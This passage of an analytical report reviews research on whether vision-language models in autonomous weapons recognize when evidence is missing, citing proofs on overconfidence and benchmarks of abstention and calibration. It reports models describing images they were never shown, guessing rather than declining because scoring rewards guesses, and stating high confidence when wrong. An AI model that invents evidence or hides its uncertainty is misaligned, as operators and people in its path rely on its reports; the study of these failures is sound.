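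With two options whose scores are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the gap is $\alpha$, and the leading option has probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}.$$

The network's confidence is 73% at $\alpha=1$, 99.3% at $\alpha=5$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=10$. It passes a 99.9% threshold just before $\alpha=7$, although the network has learned nothing about inputs that far from its training data. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises this way in almost every direction. They add that neither rescaling the probabilities nor refusing low-confidence answers will catch these inputs, since the confidence is high.

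The result shows that a weapon's high confidence is not evidence that the scene is familiar, but it does not show that a drone will be highly confident in a strange village. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. Vision-language models also contain attention and normalization steps, which fall outside this class of networks. "Far away" here means extreme pixel values, and an image of a farmer with an unfamiliar rod has ordinary ones.

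Not every kind of network has this fault. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on distance to stored examples and fade to zero as the input moves away, approach equal probabilities for all options. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary image classifiers to give low confidence on noise. This greatly lowered their confidence on noise and on some unrelated kinds of image, with little effect on accuracy.

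Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, turned that aim into a guarantee. Their system combines an ordinary classifier with two estimates: how likely the picture $x$ would be among the training images, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and how likely it would be among images in general, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Given equal weight and $K$ possible answers, the final probability of answer $y$ is

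$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\tfrac{1}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the classifier chooses among three options and gives "planting a bomb" a probability of 97%. If the picture is equally likely under both estimates, the final probability is 65%. If the picture is 99 times as likely under the estimate for images in general as under the other estimate, the final probability drops to 34%, close to an even one-third share.

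The guarantee holds because both estimates are sums of bell-shaped curves, and the curves for images in general are wider. Far enough from the training images, the wider curves always dominate, so every answer's probability ends up close to $1/K$. The theorem gives the distance at which this must happen. Meinke and Hein also proved that throughout whole neighborhoods around some images of pure noise, no answer could get more than 1.1 times its even share, which is 11% with ten classes. When they searched the same neighborhoods for inputs that fooled other detection methods, each of those methods failed on at least one dataset.

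This proof shows that a network can have low confidence where it should. A weapon could use a similar method to detect a broken sensor or a scrambled feed. But the datasets were small pictures of digits, clothing, animals and vehicles, with fixed lists of labels, and the system must be given a collection of outside images. Its measure of distance compares pixels, although it adjusts for how the training images vary. By that measure, an image of a man clearing a drain may be very close to one of a man planting a bomb, and the theorem gives no guarantee for images close to the training data.

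### When a detector can recognize unfamiliar scenes

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) take a more general approach and ask whether any method could learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs. In their setup, a learner sees only familiar examples but must produce a detector that works on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whatever the unfamiliar ones turn out to be. The problem counts as learnable if, with enough examples, the detector gets arbitrarily close to the best detector of its type in every situation the assumptions allow.

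When familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, it is provably impossible in general to learn from familiar examples alone how best to tell them apart. Suppose a picture of a kneeling man with hidden hands sometimes comes from an activity in the training data and sometimes from a new one. A detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting the picture if new activities are rare in the field, and by flagging it if they are common. The training data contain no new activities, so a detector cannot learn from them how common new activities are, however many examples it has.

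Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detection can still be learnable despite overlap if the designer knows beforehand how common unfamiliar inputs will be, but nobody knows that about a war. A designer can still decide that missing an unfamiliar scene is much worse than a needless referral, and flag every picture of this kind. The theorem allows this, but it implies that there will be more referrals and that the training data cannot show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

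Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It applies when the number of possible familiar inputs is unlimited and the detector has a fixed limit on how complicated a boundary it can draw, as is normally the case for a neural network of a given size. Infinitely many boundaries fit a finite set of examples, and unfamiliar scenes may lie in the gaps between those examples. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the results to AUROC, so dropping the threshold and requiring only that unfamiliar scenes rank below familiar ones does not solve the problem.

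For a standard type of network with separate groups, the problem does become learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but this exception is of no use to an engineer. The number of possible color images of 896 by 896 pixels has about 5.8 million digits, and Fang and colleagues show that the detector would have to be able to represent almost every way of dividing the inputs in two.

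Assumptions about the world help more. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies at least some fixed distance from all familiar ones. In that case, their method amounts to accepting an input only if it is closer than that distance to a training example and flagging everything else. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input. It also flags many familiar ones at first, but fewer as examples accumulate. They proved similar results for cases in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and one of the two groups has a smoothly varying density.

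A weapon following such a rule would refer nearly every scene at first and fewer later. In the general case, no fixed number of examples is enough for the rule, because the number needed depends on the unknown distribution of familiar scenes. If those scenes fit within a known bound, as pixel values do, a fixed number is enough, but it could be unmanageable for large images because the examples would have to cover the space of possible images closely.

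The two groups differ more in emphasis than in substance. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere, but also find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in subject and style. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing detectors may do well in practice because real data have properties that make detection easier. Both points can hold for the same drone. If it was trained in a desert, it might reliably flag a harbor but miss a new kind of desert irrigation. A manufacturer who says that a weapon recognizes unfamiliar scenes is therefore assuming something about how those scenes will differ from familiar ones, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make that assumption false.

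All these theorems concern whether a scene is familiar to the model, not whether the model interprets it correctly. A model can interpret a new scene correctly and misinterpret a familiar one, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would miss the model's errors on familiar scenes.

### Why training and testing reward a guess

A model might have useful information about its own uncertainty and still not act on it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ways of training and testing language models encourage guessing.

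A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, and ordinary training tends to produce this calibration.

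This sets no minimum rate of misread scenes for a weapon, because most of what a camera records follows patterns. It applies more naturally to arbitrary local facts, such as the color of armband a militia adopted last week. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate, since a program that answers a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. A weapon could likewise act only on a short list of targets, but it would still have to recognize when something was not on the list.

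Later training could teach a model to decline, but most tests don't reward declining. A typical test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever $p > 0$. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

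Two hypothetical models show the effect. Both read 70 of 100 roadside scenes correctly and cannot interpret the other 30, each of which has three possible answers. One declines to answer those 30 and scores 70, while the other guesses, gets about 10 right, and scores about 80. A developer who relied on the score would choose the guessing model for the drone.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer and to tell the model so in advance. Answering then pays on average only if

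$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p>t.$$

At $t=0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, and the guesser's score falls from 80 to −100. This is Chow's rule in the form of a test score. If a wrong strike is a thousand times as bad as a referral, $t$ is 0.999 and the penalty is 999 points. One error would then cancel 999 right answers, and the result of a test with a few hundred scenes would depend almost entirely on whether the model made any mistakes.

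*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, uses the term "open rubric" evaluations for tests that state their penalties. It recommends converting existing popular tests to this form, because developers pay less attention to separate tests for hallucination.

The result about scoring concerns incentives and does not prove that a particular model guesses. A military developer could train and test with its own penalties. A threshold outside the model can also work if the model attaches accurate probabilities to its guesses, but further training can make those probabilities less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4, now an old model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

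### A model that ignores the picture

Vision-language models face an additional problem, because they can often guess an answer from the question alone. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much the usual training objective penalizes this. During training, a model's loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The best possible model that uses both question and picture has an average loss of $H(A\mid Q,V)$, the uncertainty about the answer $A$ that remains given the question $Q$ and the image $V$. The best model that ignores the picture has a loss of $H(A\mid Q)$. The difference between them is

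$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q),$$

which is the information that the picture adds once the question is known. If the picture adds little, a model that never looks comes close to the minimum loss.

Suppose a training set contains clips with the question "Is this man planting a bomb?", and the answer is yes for 95% of them because people mostly saved footage of bombs. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 95% for every clip has an average loss of 0.29 bits. Assigning 50% to each answer would give a loss of 1 bit, and always assigning 100% to the correct answer would give 0. So the model gets 71% of the possible improvement over even guessing without using the clips.

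The model is also perfectly calibrated on those clips, but its confidence is the same for every clip, so it can't help in choosing which ones to refer. Its confidence would still be 95% over a real road, where perhaps one crouching man in a thousand is planting a bomb.

Ahmed and colleagues caution that although the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores pictures, training will not necessarily produce one. The argument also matters only where answers can be guessed from the question alone, and this varies widely. Across the ten subject areas they studied, seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points. To find out where a weapon's questions fall in that range, a developer has to measure it, for example by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the picture.

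Ahmed and colleagues also point out that ordinary training data pair each question with a picture it is about. The loss therefore never measures what a model does with a blank image or the wrong one, and two models with identical losses can behave completely differently when the camera fails. They suggest that in such cases a model answers about the kind of picture that would normally accompany the question, but this is an assumption in their mathematics. Experiments could test both the assumption and their proposed remedy, which is to add such cases to the training data. A simple program could catch a black frame before it reached the model, but it would not catch a feed from another drone over a similar road.

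## Experiments with missing or insufficient pictures

### Questions about pictures that are not there

The simplest experiment is to ask about a picture without sending one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to crowds. A typical question was "What is the license plate number shown?" The model should point out that there is no picture. If it instead describes the missing picture without expressing any doubt, Asadi and colleagues call the response a mirage.

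GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants, all from 2025, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide they had not been shown, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both described structures that supported their answers. Newer versions of a model did not always do better than older ones.

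Routine instructions made the problem worse. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluators often do, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction was meant to tie answers to the picture, but it also implied that there was one. The models detected a missing picture more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, until the researchers added a note that one file was attached. The software on a drone might well add such a note to every request, because it would normally have a frame to send.

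Mirages can also be biased. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached, although none was, and asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model reported diseases more often than healthy findings, and heart attacks and skin cancers were among its most common diagnoses. Developers of a military model would have reason to check whether it invents threats, though this result does not mean that it would.

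Later studies found similar rates with other materials. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, reports mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models on 19,004 samples that included unrelated and blank pictures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports rates of 45% to 88% across ten models before any retraining to make them decline. Retraining eliminated the mirages on blank pictures. The remaining errors were on real pictures of the right kind but not the ones the questions were about, which for a drone would mean a feed from the wrong road.

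### High scores without looking

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six widely used picture and video tests with the images left out. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 48% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, without the images and 76% with them. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so chance accounts for only part of the accuracy the models kept.

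The wording of the questions accounts for much of the rest. The researchers trained a small text-only language model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, so it learned which answers tend to go with which questions. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

These scores are weaker evidence about self-assessment than the license plate and crowd cases. The multiple-choice prompts required the models to select an answer, so a model that detected the missing image had no permitted way to report it. The scores do show that high accuracy on a picture test doesn't prove that a model used the pictures.

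It is harder to explain why GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Its accuracy was lower on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in 23 subject categories when the researchers didn't mention the missing image, and lower in only five.

Asadi and colleagues think the two prompts make the model work in different ways. In their view, a model told to guess relies on obvious clues, such as which option is most plausible in general. A model that proceeds as if it had seen an image invents one that fits the question, using subtler patterns learned from similar questions and answers. They present this as an inference and did not examine the model's internal activity. The guessing prompt also differed by asking the model to write out its reason, and the comparison covers only one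 model. Whatever the cause, a developer who asks a model to guess may underestimate how much it can answer without images.

### Questions the evidence cannot settle

A weapon will more often have a picture that doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Madhusudhan and colleagues built the MM-AQA benchmark for this situation. They started with existing questions that had known answers. They took science, medical and engineering questions from MMMU, the benchmark on which MMMU-Pro is based, and others from a collection of questions about long documents.

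The researchers left about half of the questions unchanged and made the rest unanswerable, using 22 kinds of change. For example, they covered parts of a diagram with black rectangles, blurred it, hid the page with the answer, or rewrote the question to ask about something the image did not show. They then tested each altered question on two vision-language models and rejected those that both could still answer. Human reviewers checked a sample of the altered questions and confirmed that 98% were unanswerable. The benchmark has 1,137 answerable and 942 unanswerable items.

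Madhusudhan and colleagues tried several setups. In the ordinary prompt, they told the model to answer directly if it clearly could, and did not mention declining. In a second prompt, they added a warning that wrong answers would do great harm and send the user to prison, and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure. In another setup, a second agent checked the first agent's answer and could replace it with "I Don't Know". They told this second agent that approving a wrong answer was worse than abstaining.

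The table shows the results on the 553 items from MMMU. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, with any answer to an unanswerable item counted as wrong.

| Model and setup | Unanswerable items declined | Answerable items right | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 1.2% | 60.7% | 99.5% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 41.7% | 59.7% | 78.4% | 59% |
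| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checking agent | 82.9% | 38.2% | 35.0% | 41% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 4.9% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 62% |
| GPT-5, warning | 37.2% | 61.8% | 77.0% | 56% |
| GPT-5, checking agent | 61.7% | 53.6% | 59.9% | 51% |

Risk is high in every row partly because nearly half the items were unanswerable by design. A drone would encounter a different proportion of unanswerable questions, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the absolute figures.

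The checking agent cut Claude's silent errors from about 370 to about 80, but it also reduced the number of correct answers from about 182 to 115. With the agent, the system answered only about a third of the items, and two in five of those answers were wrong. A weapon that performed this way would send most scenes to its operators and still misread many of the rest.

Extra rounds of discussion between the two agents did not help overall. The checked system separated answerable from unanswerable MMMU items no better than chance when it used Qwen 2.5, an open model weaker than the other two. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may have the same weaknesses.

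A simpler method worked better for Claude on these items. When told to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, it declined 62.8% of the unanswerable items and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. When told only to reason step by step, it still declined just 1.6% of the unanswerable items, so the gain came from directing the reasoning at missing evidence. On the document questions, however, the instruction to look for missing evidence cut accuracy on answerable items to 46.4%, from 67.3% with the ordinary prompt.

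### Evidence that is damaged or contradictory

In the finding most relevant to combat, Madhusudhan and colleagues showed that how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer depended on why the question was unanswerable. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, it declined 86.4% of the document questions when the researchers had removed the evidence, for example by hiding pages. It declined 71.4% when they had corrupted numbers or tables, and 37.6% when they had added a note that contradicted the document.

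The contrast was similar on the MMMU items, where Claude declined 78.5% of the questions that the researchers had rewritten to ask for something the image could not provide. It declined 43.3% when they had blurred, blocked or severely darkened the image, and 26.2% when they had cropped it or masked large parts of it.

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models decline to answer when the gap is obvious and otherwise try to reconstruct an answer from what is left. A hidden page leaves an obvious gap, but a half-masked diagram still looks like a diagram, and the question about it still seems answerable. The obvious gap may also explain why their models did so much better with missing pages than the models in the mirage experiments did with missing images. Their prompt had warned the model about mistakes, and the surrounding pages showed that something was missing, whereas a question sent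 with no image contains no such sign.

The man at the roadside at dusk is one of the harder cases. The drone's picture of him shows a kneeling figure, a road and perhaps something thin near his hands. A model can build a coherent story from those details, and the question it has been asked seems to call for one.

The figure for contradictory notes is hard to interpret because the researchers left the original document intact beneath the added note, so a model that ignored the note could still answer correctly. Whether it should decline depends on how much it should trust the note. A drone would face the same problem if a radio report identified the man as a medic while its own software classified the scene as an ambush. Ramos wanted a system that flags such conflicts, and a model that resolves them without mentioning them does the opposite. The breakdown covers one model with one prompt,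 and some categories are small, with 80 masked or cropped images, 60 blurred, blocked or darkened ones, and 85 contradictory notes.

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 ordinary images. Some have a false premise, such as a blizzard in a scene without snow. Others are too vague to answer, ask for opinions or moral judgments, or require knowledge from outside the image, such as why elephants have gathered by the water.

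The researchers took 1,000 of these questions and added visual noise to the images. The five open models they tested generally declined less often than they had with the clean images. The clean images already lacked the information needed to answer, and noise could not add it, so the models had no good reason to answer more often. Lowering the contrast, which darkened the images, made some models decline more often and others less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that noise leaves enough of a pattern to give a false impression of understanding, while low contrast hides the details a model would build on. They did not test this explanation. Pictures taken at dusk are both darker and noisier, and the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger in them.

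### What a refusal rate leaves out

Across all of MoHoBench, 28 models declined an average of 21.3% of the questions. The rates ranged from 7.4% for a model with 72 billion parameters to 55.3% for one with 90 billion, and size was only weakly related to the rate. Most of the models rarely declined questions of opinion or ethics. An operator who asked such a model whether it would be wrong to shoot the girl with the goats would therefore probably get an answer, even if it was unreliable.

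The average probably makes the models look worse than a random set of unanswerable questions would, because Zhu and colleagues kept only candidate questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. MoHoBench also contains no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark's refusal rate therefore does not measure whether a model declines only when it should. MM-AQA can test this because about half of its items have answers.

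Two older benchmarks also contain both answerable and unanswerable questions. UNK-VQA, from 2024, makes questions unanswerable through edits such as masking or copying objects in the picture or changing details in the question. MM-UPD, from 2025, pairs solvable multiple-choice questions with unsolvable versions, which either lack the correct option, offer options that do not fit the question, or show a picture that does not fit the question.

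Questions whose correct option is missing, as in the example of the farmer clearing a drain, may need a different remedy from the others. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted an open model's internal activity to make it decline more appropriately. On MM-UPD, this worked best when the picture or the options did not fit the question, and less well when the correct option was missing. They conclude that no single internal signal covers every reason for declining.

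The text of an edited question can also reveal whether it is answerable. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trained a small classifier to predict whether a question was answerable from its text and options alone. On MM-UPD it was right 90% of the time, and on the questions with a missing option it was almost never wrong, because removing the option had left a trace in the text. On UNK-VQA it did no better than always giving the more common label. A model that has never trained on MM-UPD may not detect these traces, but a model trained on it could learn to decline at the right times without using the pictures.

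He and Chen built a benchmark from unedited photographs in which the evidence is missing for natural reasons. They filtered out questions whose wording gave the answer away, and afterward their classifier performed at chance. AI models wrote the questions and checked the unanswerable ones, which is a weakness, although a human reviewer judged 93 of a sample of 100 to be correct. The questions cover counting, reading text, visible properties and positions, all of which are simpler than intent.

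### Reasoning models and newer models

A model that reasons at length before answering has more opportunity to notice missing information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used text-only questions to test whether training models to reason this way helps. Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. The researchers created others by deleting necessary facts from math and science problems.

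Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with versions of the same models that had not been trained for reasoning, and found that the training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts. Some expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Allowing a model to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but generally worse at declining unanswerable ones. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones.

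Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives is a likely explanation, since training for reasoning usually rewards only final answers that match a known correct one. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in a model whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the model abstain less often.

The two reasoning models date from early 2025, and developers could have changed their training since. The later results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that the problem persisted through that year. Those tests did not compare each model with a version that lacked training for reasoning, so they do not show whether such training caused the problem.

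Evidence on models from the second half of 2026 is thin. Several papers from that autumn test abstention, but mostly on older or smaller open models. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (October 2026) tested eight models that both interpret and edit images, using pairs of editing requests, one feasible and one not. It found that skill at editing did not ensure that a model refused the impossible request. He and Chen's September results include three commercial models, which declined an average of 16.3% of the unanswerable questions when simply asked them, compared with 11.4% for eight open models. The strongest current systems may do better, since companies can train for this directly, but in the tests so far, models with greater general ability have not reliably been better at declining.

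### Whether declining shows awareness

A serious objection to most of these experiments is that a model trained to be helpful may answer an unanswerable question because the user appears to want an answer. A low refusal rate would then show only that the model tends to answer under that prompt, not whether it can detect missing evidence. This difference matters a great deal for a weapon, because designers can change a prompt far more easily than they can add a missing ability.

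The effect of the warning in MM-AQA supports the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable MMMU items without the warning and 41.7% with it, although the pictures and questions were the same. The published rates imply that it declined only about 5% of the answerable items when warned, so the warning did not just make it more reluctant in general. For GPT-5, the corresponding rates are 37% of unanswerable items and 11% of answerable ones. Both models evidently had some information about which items were unanswerable but did not use it until the prompt included the warning.

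In a more direct test of the same point, He and Chen asked the models whether a viewer could reliably answer each question from the image, and allowed only "yes" or "no". The three commercial models answered "no" for 94.9% of the unanswerable questions, whereas they had declined 16.3% when asked to answer them. They also wrongly answered "no" for 31.6% of the answerable questions.

Suppose a drone's model were asked this question about 1,000 scenes, 100 of them impossible to read, and the same rates applied. The model would flag 95 of the 100 unreadable scenes and about 284 of the other 900. The operators would receive about 379 referrals, three-quarters of them unnecessary, and five unreadable scenes would go unflagged. Without the extra question, about 84 would go unflagged. One more question therefore brings a large improvement, provided that the operators can handle the referrals.

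Some studies look for the same information in the models' internal activity. He and Chen found that the internal activity of one small open model separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 0.90, even with the ordinary prompt, when the model answered most of the unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in text-only reasoning models, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines whether internal activity reveals mirages. Such a difference could serve as a warning signal whether or not it counts as awareness.

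The objection therefore holds for the lowest figures, since a model that declines only 1% of unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt may still recognize that others are unanswerable. But it does not account for the results with masked and cropped images. Claude declined to answer for only 26.2% of these, even under a prompt that threatened disaster if it was wrong and explicitly allowed it to say that it did not know. Some unwillingness may have remained, but the more natural reading is that the model often failed to recognize how much was missing.

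A high refusal rate can also mislead. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave 900 MoHoBench questions to three small open models and changed only the instructions. With no added instruction, the models declined 14% to 35% of the questions. Telling them to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised this by 19 to 45 percentage points. On their own, these results make it look as if the models were responding to the evidence.

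But a vaguer instruction, to refuse any request that "should not be answered", raised refusals by 18 to 41 points even though it didn't mention evidence. It affected the smallest model more than the instruction about evidence did. As a control, the researchers tried an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which should have made no difference because the questions were harmless. It had little effect on two of the three models in most cases, but raised the smallest model's refusals by 10 to 13 points.

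Suresh and colleagues also sorted the refusals by the reason the model gave. Under the first two instructions, the model cited a problem with the evidence in between 66% and 84% of the new refusals and gave no clear reason in most of the others. A stated reason is more informative than none, but a model can cite insufficient evidence just because the prompt has mentioned it.

Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in two models and raised them by 15 in the third. Individual decisions were less stable than these totals suggest. With the image and question unchanged, moving a single instruction changed whether the model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model and the instruction.

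For a weapon, this makes the prompt part of the safety system. One version of the software might refer the roadside figure to an operator and another might not, even with the same camera, model and man. A developer who rewrote or moved one sentence of the prompt would have to test the weapon's referrals again, and results obtained with one prompt would be weak evidence of how a weapon with a different prompt would behave.

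## Experiments on whether stated confidence follows the evidence

Designers who do not want to rely on a model's refusals can set a threshold on its confidence, provided that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and falls when the evidence gets worse. Studies from 2026 have measured how well current models meet the first condition, but most experiments that removed evidence used older or smaller models.

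### How well current models rank their answers

*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve recent models raw satellite data from 56 places and asked 238 questions about changes on the ground, such as whether a lake had shrunk. The models worked as agents, writing and running their own programs to analyze the data. They answered each question three times and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. The table shows results for five of the models on the 226 questions that the data could settle, excluding refusals.

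| Model | AUROC | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Answers with confidence of 0.9 or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 36.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
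| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78, which means that a wrong answer received higher confidence than a right one about one time in five. For Gemini 3 Flash, this happened one time in three. The lowest AUROC among the twelve models was 0.63, where chance is 0.5, so every model's confidence carried some information about whether its answers were right.

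The better models' stated confidence was informative enough to be useful. The published rates imply that about 7% of the answers GPT-6 Astra gave were wrong, but only about 1% of those with a confidence of 0.9 or more. A system that referred every answer below 0.9 would have kept fewer than half of the answers. It would still have made about eleven times as many errors as would be acceptable in a weapon, if a wrong strike is a thousand times as bad as a referral. The same threshold would have cut Gemini 3 Flash's error rate only from 19% to 15%.

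A stated confidence of 0.9 also means different things from different models. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 90% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.9 would have referred nearly everything. A designer would have to choose a threshold for each model and recheck it after each model update.

A model could produce some of the ranking by recognizing hard types of question, without noticing any particular mistake. All twelve models reported lower confidence and made more errors on questions that required them to map a change from the imagery than on questions whose answers they could compute directly. But if GPT-6 Astra had given one fixed confidence figure for each type, its AUROC across them would have been only about 0.62, so its confidence must have contained information beyond the question type.

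When accuracy fell, confidence did not always fall by a similar amount. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was 13.5 points lower on the mapping questions than on the computed ones, and its confidence was 11 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 25.7 points lower, but its confidence was only 3 points lower.

Most of these agents rarely looked at images, which is a larger reason for caution in applying the results to a weapon. GPT-6 Astra opened an average of about one image for every four runs, and three leading models gave almost the same answers when Zhang and colleagues removed the image viewer. The results therefore mainly show how well models judge their own data analysis, which may be a different skill from judging a blurry figure at the roadside.

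### Overconfidence in June and July 2026

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested visual judgment more directly in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They showed 19 models 198 faces, one at a time. A third were real photographs and the rest were AI-made versions of the same people. The models had to say whether each face was real, rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and give a one-sentence reason. The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026 and five new releases about four weeks later.

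Overconfidence here means average confidence minus accuracy, with real and AI-made faces weighted equally. Most of the June models were overconfident. The most overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick, had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%, a gap of 29 points. Among the July models, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

Higher accuracy alone can close such a gap, even if a model reports the same confidence for every face. The difference between a model's average confidence when right and when wrong is better evidence of progress. For most of the June models, this difference was within 2 points of zero, and some were more confident when they were wrong. The difference was 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.3 for Claude Fable 5, compared with 7.8 for the best June model.

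This is real progress on one narrow task, but it may not carry over to roadside scenes. The portraits were clear and centered, each was either real or fake, and two image generators had produced all the fakes. The real photographs came from a public collection, the test images had been online since August 2025, and a public data release shows which of them are real. The images or the answers may therefore have been in some models' training data.

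Calibration also depends on the proportion of real and fake images. Claude Fable 5 detected every AI-made face but also called 15 of the 66 real photographs fake. If only 10 of 1,000 portraits were fake, a model with those error rates would flag about 235 portraits, and 96% of the flags would be wrong. Confidence that looked well calibrated in the test would then be far too high unless the model lowered it. A drone could make the same kind of mistake by identifying farmers as bombers on a road where almost everyone is a farmer.

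The results also depended on which four labeled examples each model saw first. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.8% with the original examples to 84.5% with a different set. Its near-perfect calibration result applies only to the original examples.

Accuracy also varied unpredictably between related models. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship in the June group, got 64.0% right, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 86.7%. If accuracy differs this much within one family on one task, a good result on portraits is weak evidence of how well the same model would judge its own reading of an unfamiliar street. No model appears in both this study and EarthRecord, so comparing them cannot show whether a model that is well calibrated on one task tends to be well calibrated on another.

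Operators would also have to look at the confidence number, because none of the 3,738 reasons that Kim and colleagues collected expressed uncertainty or mentioned a guess. In an earlier study with the same portraits, 49% of people said they had relied partly on intuition.

### A video with most of its frames removed

Ortiz tested whether confidence falls when evidence is removed. With 15 to 18 frames per video, a confidence threshold of 0.71 cut the error rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 23.6% to 9.4%. Ortiz then repeated the same 300 questions with six frames per video, and the median confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz concludes that the model does not recognize when it lacks evidence, because its confidence barely changed after it lost two-thirds of the visual information.

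The paper's own figures support a milder conclusion. Ortiz acknowledges that removing two-thirds of a video's frames does not remove two-thirds of what a question requires, because neighboring frames are often nearly identical. Without a threshold, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points, from 76.4% to 72.6%. Average confidence fell by 3.2 points, which is close to the drop expected of a well-calibrated model.

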